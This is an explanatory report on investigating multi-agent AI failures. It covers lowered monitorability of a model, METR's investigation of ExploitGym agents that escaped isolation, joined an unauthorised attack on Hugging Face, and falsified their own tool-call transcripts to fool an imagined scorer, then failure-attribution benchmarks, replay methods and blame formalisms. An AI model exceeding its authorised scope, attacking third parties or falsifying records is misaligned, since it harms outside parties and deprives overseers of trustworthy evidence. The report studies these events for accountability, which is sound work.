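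Astra's model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability is the extent to which a model's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour to a reader. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors, but cautions that most of the evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade them. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and its broader tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

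These results make it harder to draw conclusions from what an agent's reasoning leaves out. If the reasoning states that an action is forbidden and the agent then takes it, an investigator has strong evidence that the agent had received the limit. If the reasoning never mentions the limit, the investigator can conclude much less, especially with a model that can control what it writes. The results do not show that Astra misstates its reasons in ordinary work. They also do not directly measure whether its stated reasons are the real causes of its choices, since a model can reveal that it is cheating without revealing why.

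Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's design, which repeats some of its internal computation in loops. They worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people can't read any of a model's reasoning. Logs of such a model could still show what an agent was authorised to do and what inputs it received, but they would lack the best available evidence of how it made its choices.

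### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must exploit one specified weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

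Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their raw chains of thought. To check how complete the transcripts were, they took 100 random messages and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They traced 93 to the exact action and nearly all the rest to a particular agent. METR estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

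OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The researchers did not learn that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts until their third visit, after OpenAI had given them a much larger set. An investigator who sees only the records a company has selected may therefore miss important findings, even if the company acts in good faith.

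The records show that the attack was not authorised. The task instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified weakness, and one agent noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server. Another recognised that the attack was out of scope, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This agent restated the limit and went ahead anyway, so the limit had not been lost in a handoff. Some agents treated the message board as an authority and asked for consent there, but the board had no power to give it.

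The records also show that much of the behaviour stemmed from a false belief. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and had worked out another way to produce the hidden data. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the data. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

On motive, METR concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want information about how the scorer worked, rather than the answers to their tasks. A model labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several motives:

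| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two figures are too close to identify the main motive. When the model had to choose one motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other runs for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail and believes the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The agents' behaviour is better evidence that the scorer was the main motive. They could already produce the hidden data, so they had little use for an answer key, but they still had no way to convince the scorer they imagined.

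METR is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones, mainly because the transcripts were too long for people to read. The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The model made errors that the researchers took some time to notice, including leaving a large amount of data out of one draft chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's innocuous description of a malicious change was deceptive. In a follow-up review, another copy of the model suggested that the concern might be overstated, partly because the change had been approved on the message board. METR found no specific lies in the analysis but could not rule them out.

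In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had altered the record of a tool call so that it no longer matched what happened. The agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not human investigators, and all the examples METR found were small and obvious tests. More skilful falsification would be harder to detect, so METR can't exclude it. Hash chains and signatures would not have prevented the falsification, because the information was already false when it entered the transcript. A separate record of what ran, kept where the agents couldn't reach it, might have exposed the mismatch.

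Outsiders can see less of the evidence than METR could. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim passages of reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others.

METR could not determine why many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or whether they would eventually have fooled a scorer. OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, and METR had no access to it, so METR could not rerun the model with different inputs to test what had influenced it.

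The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests, but METR did not investigate this. The Decoder reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

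## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Few failures get an investigation like METR's. Most are small, such as a wrong invoice in a draft batch, and an engineer has to find the cause from the trace. Researchers call this "failure attribution", which means identifying the agent and the step that caused a system to fail.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the line that went wrong, but an agent's bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. An engineer who looks only at the step where the problem appeared may therefore fix the wrong agent.

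### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause by what would have happened otherwise. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake at step *t*, keep all the earlier steps, replace the mistake with a correct action and let the later steps follow from it. Call the corrected run τ′. The mistake is a decisive error if

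*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the moment when the run could no longer be saved:

decisive step = min { *t* : every feasible continuation after step *t* fails }

They add a rule that an error doesn't yet make failure inevitable if a later agent has the job of catching it. If that agent misses the error, the miss is the decisive step.

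The vendor payments show how the definitions can lead to different agents. Suppose a run goes like this:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks for the invoices in the payment queue |
| 2 | Records agent | Can't read the number on one scanned invoice and invents "INV-2093" |
| 3 | Checking agent | Has the job of matching invoices to purchase orders, and reports that all of them match |
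| 4 | Payments agent | Drafts a batch that includes INV-2093 |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Tells the employee that the batch is ready |

The run fails because the batch contains an invoice that doesn't exist. A correct action at either step 2 or step 3 would have prevented this. Zhang and colleagues choose the earlier step, so they attribute the failure to the records agent. Chen and colleagues consider the run recoverable after step 2, because the checking agent could still catch the error. It became unrecoverable at step 3, so they attribute the failure to the checking agent. Without a checking agent in the system, the records agent would be responsible under both definitions.

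Each answer suggests a sensible repair. An engineer could have the records agent report that a number is unreadable instead of guessing it, or could make the checking agent look up every number. The second repair would also catch errors by other agents.

Both definitions are imprecise. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this means the later mistakes are corrected too, so even a harmless slip at step 1 would count as decisive. Chen and colleagues' formula leaves out the rule about roles, and only that rule puts the decisive step at the check. Without it, a successful continuation is feasible even after step 3, because the payments agent might happen to notice that INV-2093 is missing from the ledger.

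### The starting point in 2025

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from 184 failures in 127 systems. People designed one of these systems, Magentic-One, which has five agents, and an algorithm assembled the others for particular tasks. The tasks were questions that require several steps, such as searching the web and reading files.

Three experts labelled the decisive error in each log by reading it, without rerunning anything. This took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed those cases until they agreed.

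The researchers then tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the agent and the step. In the first, it read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, the log was repeatedly halved, and GPT-4o chose the half it judged to contain the error. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task.

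| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's best figures, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from different methods. The method that was best at finding the agent did worse than chance at finding the step. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

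The methods were more useful in aggregate. Across the Magentic-One logs, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure. A developer could use this to decide which agent to improve, but could learn little from it about any single run.

### The effect of full traces

The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. In the run above, such a log would include the invoice number INV-2093 but not the scanned invoice, so nobody could tell whether the records agent invented the number or copied it. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

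TraceElephant is a benchmark of 220 failures with full traces from three systems. The traces include each agent's complete input, the tool logs, the agents' instructions and the design of the system. One of the systems, SWE-Agent, is a single coding agent, and the benchmark treats its planning and tool-use modules as separate components.

The best method that only read the traces used an agent that could look up individual steps. It found the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the trace:

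| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No system information | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Without the inputs, accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure fell by more than a third. This is good evidence for recording inputs, because the failures, labels and model were the same in every row. Comparing 65.9% with the 53.5% on Who&When is less informative, since the two benchmarks use different failures and definitions of the cause.

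Re-execution raised the figures slightly, to 66.7% for the agent and 33.3% for the step. The three-point gain for the step is about seven of the 220 failures. The method picks up to three suspected steps, changes the input to each so that the agent avoids the suspected error, and observes the next three steps. It doesn't finish the task, so it can't show that the run would have succeeded.

Early errors remained hard to find. In Magentic-One, accuracy in identifying the decisive step was 52% when that step came in the last third of the run and 8% when it came in the first third. Engineers need the most help with these errors, because the visible symptom is furthest from the cause.

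The human labels are uncertain too. Before discussion, the three annotators' agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So even with full traces and a shared definition, they chose different steps fairly often. It is unclear how many traces these figures cover, because the paper also describes dividing the traces evenly among the annotators, and agreement can only be measured on traces that at least two people labelled.

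### Results from late 2026

More recent methods do better on the original benchmark. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model read the trace and records its hidden states, the internal numbers it computes for each step, instead of asking it for a verdict. A much smaller network, trained on separate runs with labelled causes, uses these numbers to rank the steps. The table shows how often each method put the labelled step first on Who&When. The GPT-4o figures come from Zhang and colleagues and the others from Jin and colleagues.

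| Method | Systems built by an algorithm | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| CHIEF, using DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

CHIEF turns the log into a graph of causes and searches backwards through it. With both kinds of system weighted equally, the best accuracy in identifying the step that caused a failure has risen from about 14% to about 39%, achieved by ReCast. These figures are roughly comparable, although Jin and colleagues left out two of the 184 failures and counted only actions by models as possible causes.

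ReCast's best result is 91.4%, on a newer benchmark called Who&When Pro, but Jin and colleagues had trained it on other tasks from that benchmark. Random guessing also works better on this test. It was right 25.7% of the time, which suggests that many runs have only a few candidate steps. GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted to read one step at a time, reached 63.6%. A company with its own agents and no labelled failures should expect results closer to those on Who&When, where the training data came from elsewhere.

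Even figures for the same benchmark may not be comparable. On TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues reported that ReCast scored 35.7% for the system CaptainAgent and 27.0% for Magentic-One. Chen and colleagues reported 30.6% and 30.8% for their own best method without re-execution, so ReCast seems better on CaptainAgent and worse on Magentic-One. Their results also differ widely for models that read the whole log at once. GPT-4o scored 29.4% and 25.2% in Chen and colleagues' tests, while the newer Luna scored 14.9% and 8.2% in Jin and colleagues'. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so the two teams probably gave the models different information or counted steps differently.

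A method may also score well because the labelled step tends to fall in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always names the last step. On three sets of airline and retail runs, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time and beat every trained method they tried. Agents in those runs often failed by leaving something out, so the labelled step tended to be the one where they gave up. The decisive step comes earlier in other benchmarks, so the rule wouldn't work everywhere. Still, a score of 80% means little without comparing it with a simple rule like this one.

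### Changing one step and running it again

All of these methods try to match human labels. Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause directly, by changing a step and observing whether the outcome changes. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes the procedure for a single agent, and it extends naturally to several:

1. Record every model output and tool result during the run, so that software can rebuild the exact state before any step.
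2. Choose a step and restore the state just before it. The earlier steps stay as they were.
3. Have the same model choose its action at that step again.
4. Let the run continue to its end.
5. Repeat this many times and calculate how often the bad outcome occurs.
6. Compare this rate with the original run, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

Shah's software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model.

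The results need careful reading, because every later step runs again as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that the records agent makes up a number in 40% of runs, that the checking agent misses it half the time, and that no other agent ever notices. Rerunning the failed vendor-payment run from each step would give these rates:

| Step chosen again | Reruns with the false invoice |
|---|---|
| 1. Orchestrator's request | 20% |
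| 2. Records agent's list | 20% |
| 3. Checking agent's report | 50% |
| 4. Payments agent's draft | 100% |
| 5. Orchestrator's message | 100% |

The orchestrator's request seems to matter as much as the records agent's list, although nothing was wrong with the request. Starting again at step 1 also reruns the records agent and the checking agent, and the whole improvement comes from those reruns, so the size of the effect doesn't identify the cause.

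Shah solves this by choosing the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, which he calls the point of commitment. In this example it is step 3, the checking agent's report. The rule finds the last opportunity to avoid the failure, so here it matches Chen and colleagues' definition, not Zhang and colleagues'. An engineer could test the records agent by forcing the correct invoice number at step 2 and letting the rest run. If the batch then came out right, the invented number would count as a decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

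Random variation makes small numbers of reruns unreliable. If 5 of 10 reruns go wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from about 24% to 76%. If 50 of 100 go wrong, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%, but testing every step of a 30-step run this way takes 3,000 partial runs.

Which agent is identified can also depend on how many reruns the engineer pays for. Suppose the payments agent would notice the false number 2% of the time. A hundred reruns would probably not distinguish this from zero, so the point of commitment would stay at step 3. Several thousand would, and it would move to step 4.

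Some failures occur only when two steps both go wrong, and testing one step at a time can't show how much each step contributed. Shah handles these cases with the Shapley value, which divides an effect among several contributors.

Replaying a run also has practical obstacles. Models run as online services can give different outputs for the same input even at their most predictable setting, so Shah measures how often a replay reproduces the original actions. The tools have to be simulated, because investigators can't repeat a real action, such as paying a vendor, a hundred times. The original model must also still be available, which it wasn't when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. Shah tested his method only on artificial examples whose causes he had built in. It found those causes, but this is weak evidence of how well it works on long runs with real models.

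### Judging a diagnosis by whether it works

Replay can also test whether a proposed repair works. A simple rerun isn't enough, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without the repair. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that regenerating a whole task confuses a real repair with a lucky rerun.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a control to separate the two. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is the difference:

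causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The placebo matters a great deal. When the software restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures in the simulated back office of an online shop. They chose failures that tended to recur, so the results don't cover one-off errors. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. No difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable. There were five failures that no model repaired.

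In one run, an agent handled a customer's claim for late deliveries but failed to send a complete email about the compensation. Nine models repaired the run by rewriting the email at step 43. With seven of these repairs, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, and with the other two it succeeded in four, compared with one under the placebo. Three other models made the agent open an order at step 34. With two of these repairs it succeeded in three of five continuations, and with the third it succeeded in one, compared with none under the placebo. Changing a refund at step 42 led to no successes, compared with three under the placebo.

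A score of 51.3 points can't be compared with ReCast's 45.4% or Chen and colleagues' 33.3%, because those figures count how often a method found the labelled step, while ReplayRCA accepts any step from which one change rescues the run. A model can also be better at one of these tasks than the other. GPT-6 Astra came eighth by actual repairs, but it would have come first if Canale and Soulis had scored models by how often they chose the step that the other models favoured.

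Finding an error afterwards is also different from preventing it. In a second test, models watched a run as it happened and could replace one action before it took effect, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished runs but 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. It often intervened too early and made the agent read something, and the agent could then repeat its mistake. Only one of the four models tested in both roles had a clear gap, so the result may not be typical.

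Every run in ReplayRCA involves a single agent, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The benchmark demonstrates a good way to test repairs, but it does not measure how well these models would diagnose a failure that passed through several agents.

### More than one valid answer

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that each failure has one correct cause. An agent can often reach a goal by several routes. An analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first may blame an early decision to write code, while another may find that decision reasonable and blame a later error in the code.

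To test this, they asked three experts to mark every faulty step in 289 runs. The experts worked independently, with no guidance on which strategy was right. Of the steps that at least one expert marked:

- all three experts marked 16.2%;
- two experts marked 27.8%;
- only one expert marked 56.1%.

The experts clearly disagreed about what counts as a mistake. It is less certain that they would have disagreed about the decisive mistake, because nobody asked them to choose one. An expert who marks ten small slips and another who marks only the worst may still agree on which was the worst. The first-round disagreement in TraceElephant supports the objection more directly, because those annotators had to choose a single step.

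In and colleagues also argue that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. They had six models analyse each run three times, ranked the steps by how often a model named them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs of Magentic-One, where random rankings scored 0.13. It scored 0.79 on systems built by an algorithm, compared with 0.31 for random rankings.

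These results are well above chance, but the scale gives partial credit for rankings that are nearly right, and most of the models are newer than the GPT-4o that Zhang and colleagues used. Some of the improvement may come from these differences rather than from accepting several answers.

One reply is that an engineer fixing the system has to choose what to change first, and a list of equally valid causes doesn't help with that. In and colleagues accept the need for an order and recommend starting with the steps that every expert marked. The late-delivery run suggests that there can be more than one useful starting point, since changes at step 43 and step 34 both helped. Luan and colleagues similarly conclude that engineers can use a local symptom to guide an effective repair without identifying a single root cause.

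An engineer repairing the system can therefore reasonably choose one step, even if other choices are equally valid. If the fix doesn't work, the engineer can try another step. Using the same choice to assign blame is riskier. Suppose one supplier built the records agent, another built the checking agent, and the company wants one of them to cover a loss. The definition of a decisive error could determine which supplier pays, and no later test would show that the company had picked the wrong one.

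### Fault, foreseeability and harmful successes

A decisive error may not be anyone's fault. Suppose the records agent correctly copies the number from a skilfully forged invoice. The batch would have succeeded if the agent had left the invoice out, so an annotator could label this step decisive, although the agent had no reason to doubt the document. Chen and colleagues' rule about roles comes closer to a judgement of fault because it depends on whose job it was to catch the error, but it doesn't depend on whether that agent had the information to do so.

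These methods also look for causes only among the steps of the run, so they can't trace a failure to the employee who wrote a vague request or the developer who gave the checking agent no access to the purchase orders. Chen and colleagues stopped their reruns after three steps partly because they found that many failures stem from "systemic design issues", which correcting one step may not overcome. A method that has to select a step will still select one when the failure comes from the system's design.

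Finding the step that caused a failure doesn't establish that anyone could have expected the failure when they designed or deployed the system, because attribution relies on hindsight. In many of the tests, the model that looked for the error had the correct answer to the task, but the agents didn't. An engineer may likewise discover afterwards that opening one more order would have prevented the failure.

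Who&When and TraceElephant contain only failed runs, and under Zhang and colleagues' definition a successful run has no decisive error. But a system can cause harm while completing its task. The MASDRIFT results for three-level hierarchies imply that at least 18% of tasks succeeded despite an unauthorised action, and a method that starts from task failure would miss these cases.

Shah's replay can cover such cases because the engineer decides which outcome counts as bad. For the vendor payments, the bad outcome could be "a payment went out without approval", even if every amount was correct. But the engineer has to recognise the harm before the software can look for its cause.

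## Dividing responsibility among several agents

Blaming a harm on one agent and one step can be unfair, because several agents may have contributed to it. Suppose a company uses two checking agents, A and B, and its payments service releases a payment as soon as either of them approves it. A forged invoice arrives, and both agents approve it.

Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" a particular action. Here the harm would still have happened if only one checker had refused, because the other's approval was enough to release the money. Under this test, neither approval counts as a cause, even though the checkers could have stopped the payment by both refusing.

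### How close an action came to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by asking whether an action would have been decisive in different circumstances. They build on a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, an action is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change to the other facts. Its degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1)

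where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the action becomes decisive. An action that isn't a cause has degree 0.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 11–0, five of the other voters have to switch sides before one more switch would change the result. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six voters on the winning side could change the result by switching, so each has degree 1.

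With the two checkers, only one change is needed to make A's approval decisive, which is for B to refuse. A therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and so does B by the same reasoning. If the payments service had required both approvals, a refusal by either checker would have stopped the payment, so each would have degree 1.

An agent's degree of responsibility depends on how the modeller represents the events. Suppose A's approval released the payment and B's arrived a minute later. In a model with only the two approvals, each checker has degree 1/2. In a model that also includes which approval released the money, B has degree 0 because its approval had no effect. A then has degree 1 if the model allows a hypothetical case in which B approves and the service still doesn't pay, or 1/2 if the modeller rules that case out as unrealistic. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same structure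 with two children who throw rocks at a bottle.

The degree also does not reflect how many others were involved. The only voter in a 1–0 election has degree 1, and so does every voter for the winner in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might be a better name.

"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" suggests weighting actions by size. In its example, two people dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999, and the porch collapses. The paper gives each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but this seems to be a mistake. Removing either load would have saved the porch, so both people have degree 1 under the paper's definition, and the proposed weights don't change that.

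### Shares that add up

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, can also divide a harm. Agent *i* receives the share

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of agents, and the sum covers every group *S* that leaves out agent *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is 1 if the errors of that group alone would have caused the harm, and 0 otherwise. In practice, one can add the errors one at a time in every possible order and count how often each agent's error changes the outcome from no harm to harm.

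Suppose a bad payment goes out if a proposing agent, P, wrongly proposes it and at least one of the two checkers wrongly approves it. All three make their errors. There are six possible orders:

| Order of errors | Error that tips the outcome |
|---|---|
| P, A, B | A |
| P, B, A | B |
| A, P, B | P |
| B, P, A | P |
| A, B, P | P |
| B, A, P | P |

The proposer's error changes the outcome in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3 and each checker's is 1/6. If the company wanted to divide a loss of £2,150 in these proportions, it would attribute about £1,433 to the proposer and £358 to each checker.

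For the same events, Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility are 1 for the proposer and 1/2 for each checker. The proposer could have prevented the payment on its own, while each checker could have prevented it only if the other had also refused. The degrees add up to 2 because each one measures how close a single action came to being decisive, not a share of a fixed total. One agent's degree can therefore be high without making another's low.

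The case for the Shapley value rests on three conditions that Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, set out for dividing a group's blame:

- the individual shares add up to the blame of the whole group;
- renaming the agents changes nothing;
- an agent that contributes at least as much to every group's blame in one scenario as in another receives at least as much blame.

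The Shapley value is the only division that meets all three conditions, but someone can reject them. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and can't always be divided among them.

Both measures also assign a checker less responsibility when other checkers fail. Adding a third careless checker to the example lowers each checker's Shapley share from 1/6 to 1/12 and its degree of responsibility from 1/2 to 1/3. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that this conflicts with a standard principle of American tort law, under which one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink when another also caused the injury.

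### Knowledge and the cost of acting differently

An agent can cause harm without any reason to expect it. Chockler and Halpern therefore distinguish responsibility from blame, which they define as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected its action to carry:

blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

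Suppose checker A thinks an invoice has a 10% chance of being forged, and that B has a 50% chance of approving a forgery.

| Situation | Probability | A's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice is genuine | 0.90 | 0 |
| Invoice is forged, B refuses | 0.05 | 1 |
| Invoice is forged, B approves | 0.05 | 1/2 |

A's blame for approving is 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. But if A had received a warning that the supplier's bank details had just changed, a careful checker would have put the chance of forgery at 80%. Judged by the careful checker's beliefs, A's blame would be 0.6. Chockler and Halpern leave open whether to judge an agent by what it believed or by what it ought to have believed. In their example, a doctor didn't know about a drug's side effects, and a lawyer would try to persuade the court to judge the doctor by the medical literature.

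Friedenberg and Halpern also consider how hard it would have been to act differently, and they address a problem with groups. In their example, a hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten overfish. Each fisherman expects ten others to overfish whatever he does, so he overfishes too. Because none of them believes he can change the outcome, each has almost no individual blame, although together they clearly cause the loss.

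Their solution is to judge the group by what it could have achieved through coordination:

group blame = δ × (*N* − extra cost)/*N*

δ is the amount by which coordination would have reduced the probability of the harm, and *N* sets how much the cost counts. The group's blame is the highest value that any feasible form of coordination gives, and the Shapley value divides it among the members.

In a worked example, a committee of seven rejects a bill that everyone wanted to pass. One member who voted no believed that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that members could raise these chances by pressuring one another. If all seven had applied pressure, the chance of the bill passing would have risen by about 45 percentage points. After the deduction for cost, the group's blame is 0.390 and this member's is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost her 500 instead of 2,000, her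 blame would have been 0.120. A member who voted yes still gets 0.022 under her beliefs, because she could have pressured the others.

How easily software agents can coordinate depends mostly on the developer. Two checkers that can message each other could discuss a suspicious invoice with little effort, so as a group they would be quite blameworthy for missing it. If the developer kept them apart to make their judgements independent, they could not coordinate and would be less blameworthy as a group. The calculation includes the developer's decision only if the developer is counted as one of the agents.

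### Agents that act in sequence

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent only one action, but agents in a real run act many times and respond to what they see. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends the analysis to these cases. It uses the process named in its title, a standard mathematical model of several agents acting step by step, each with only a partial view of the situation.

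In one of their examples, adapted to payments, an agent pays a bad invoice on Monday and would have paid it on Tuesday if it had still been outstanding. Preventing the payment requires changing both what the agent did on Monday and what it would have done on Tuesday. The but-for test therefore counts the agent's inaction on Tuesday as part of the cause, which is odd because the invoice had already been paid by then.

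Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an agent's action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the hypothetical run as it had in the actual one. In the hypothetical run, the agent would have seen an unpaid invoice on Tuesday, so under their proposal Tuesday's action is a background condition and Monday's payment is the cause.

The same example shows a flaw in the degree of responsibility. An agent that would have paid only on Monday has degree 1, but one that would have tried again on Tuesday has degree 1/2, because its own second attempt counts as another necessary change. Its persistence in the mistake therefore lowers its degree of responsibility. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own background conditions out of the count, which gives both agents degree 1. They also take a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome, instead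 of using only the cause that gives the agent the highest degree. A cause that includes none of the agent's actions counts as zero in this average.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a card game between two teams of two, played with four to eight cards per hand. For each hand size, they analysed 50 games that the team under study failed to win. With six cards, the two agents on that team took 12 actions in total per game. In at least half of these games, the Halpern–Pearl definition included two or more actions in causes when the agent would have had different information, and the but-for test included three or more. Correcting this changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, with a maximum combined change of between 50% and 112%, depending on the method. The experiment shows that the choice of definition affects how much responsibility the agents are assigned. It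 can't show that the new definition is right, because it counts breaches of a condition that the researchers proposed themselves.

Such numbers should be read with caution, as one drawn game shows. The game had 19 combinations of causes and alternative actions that would have led to a win. As the researchers took more of this information into account, the larger share of responsibility moved from one agent to its partner, although the events and the definition of a cause stayed the same.

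Earlier, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divided the blame for poor performance in general, measured as the gap between the agents' average result and the best they could have achieved. They found that the Shapley value can increase an agent's blame when the agent does better. The table shows how with an invented example, giving the number of errors, out of ten, that a checking agent catches using the records it receives.

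| Records supplied | Full matching | Spot check |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 0 | 1 |
| Complete | 10 | 1 |

When the records agent supplies incomplete records, the checker does best with a spot check, which catches one error, while full matching catches none. But choosing the spot check raises the checker's Shapley blame from 0.5 to 4.5. If the checker had chosen full matching, the records agent alone could have raised the number of errors caught to ten by supplying complete records, so it would have received nearly all the blame. After a spot check, both agents would have had to act differently to reach ten, so they share the blame equally.

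Developers who trained or selected agents by their Shapley blame scores would therefore encourage this checker to make the useless choice. Agents might also respond to these scores directly. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026), which also uses the Shapley value, calculates stable strategies for agents that trade off responsibility against reward.

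Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can simultaneously distribute all the blame, treat equal agents equally, spare agents that make no difference and avoid raising an agent's blame for doing better. Their alternative distributes less than the full amount and guarantees only a weaker form of the last condition. Blaming each agent for what it could have improved alone meets that condition in full, but has the same weakness as the but-for test. It assigned no blame in an experiment with four agents where at least two had to change to improve the result.

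They also consider an investigator who is unsure how the agents usually behave. Their principle, named after the jurist William Blackstone, is that this uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame. To follow it, the investigator gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with any plausible account of the agents' behaviour. In the experiments, relying on a single best estimate typically led to too much blame for an agent. The cautious method never did, but it assigned less and less blame as uncertainty grew.

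### Responsibility that comes with a role

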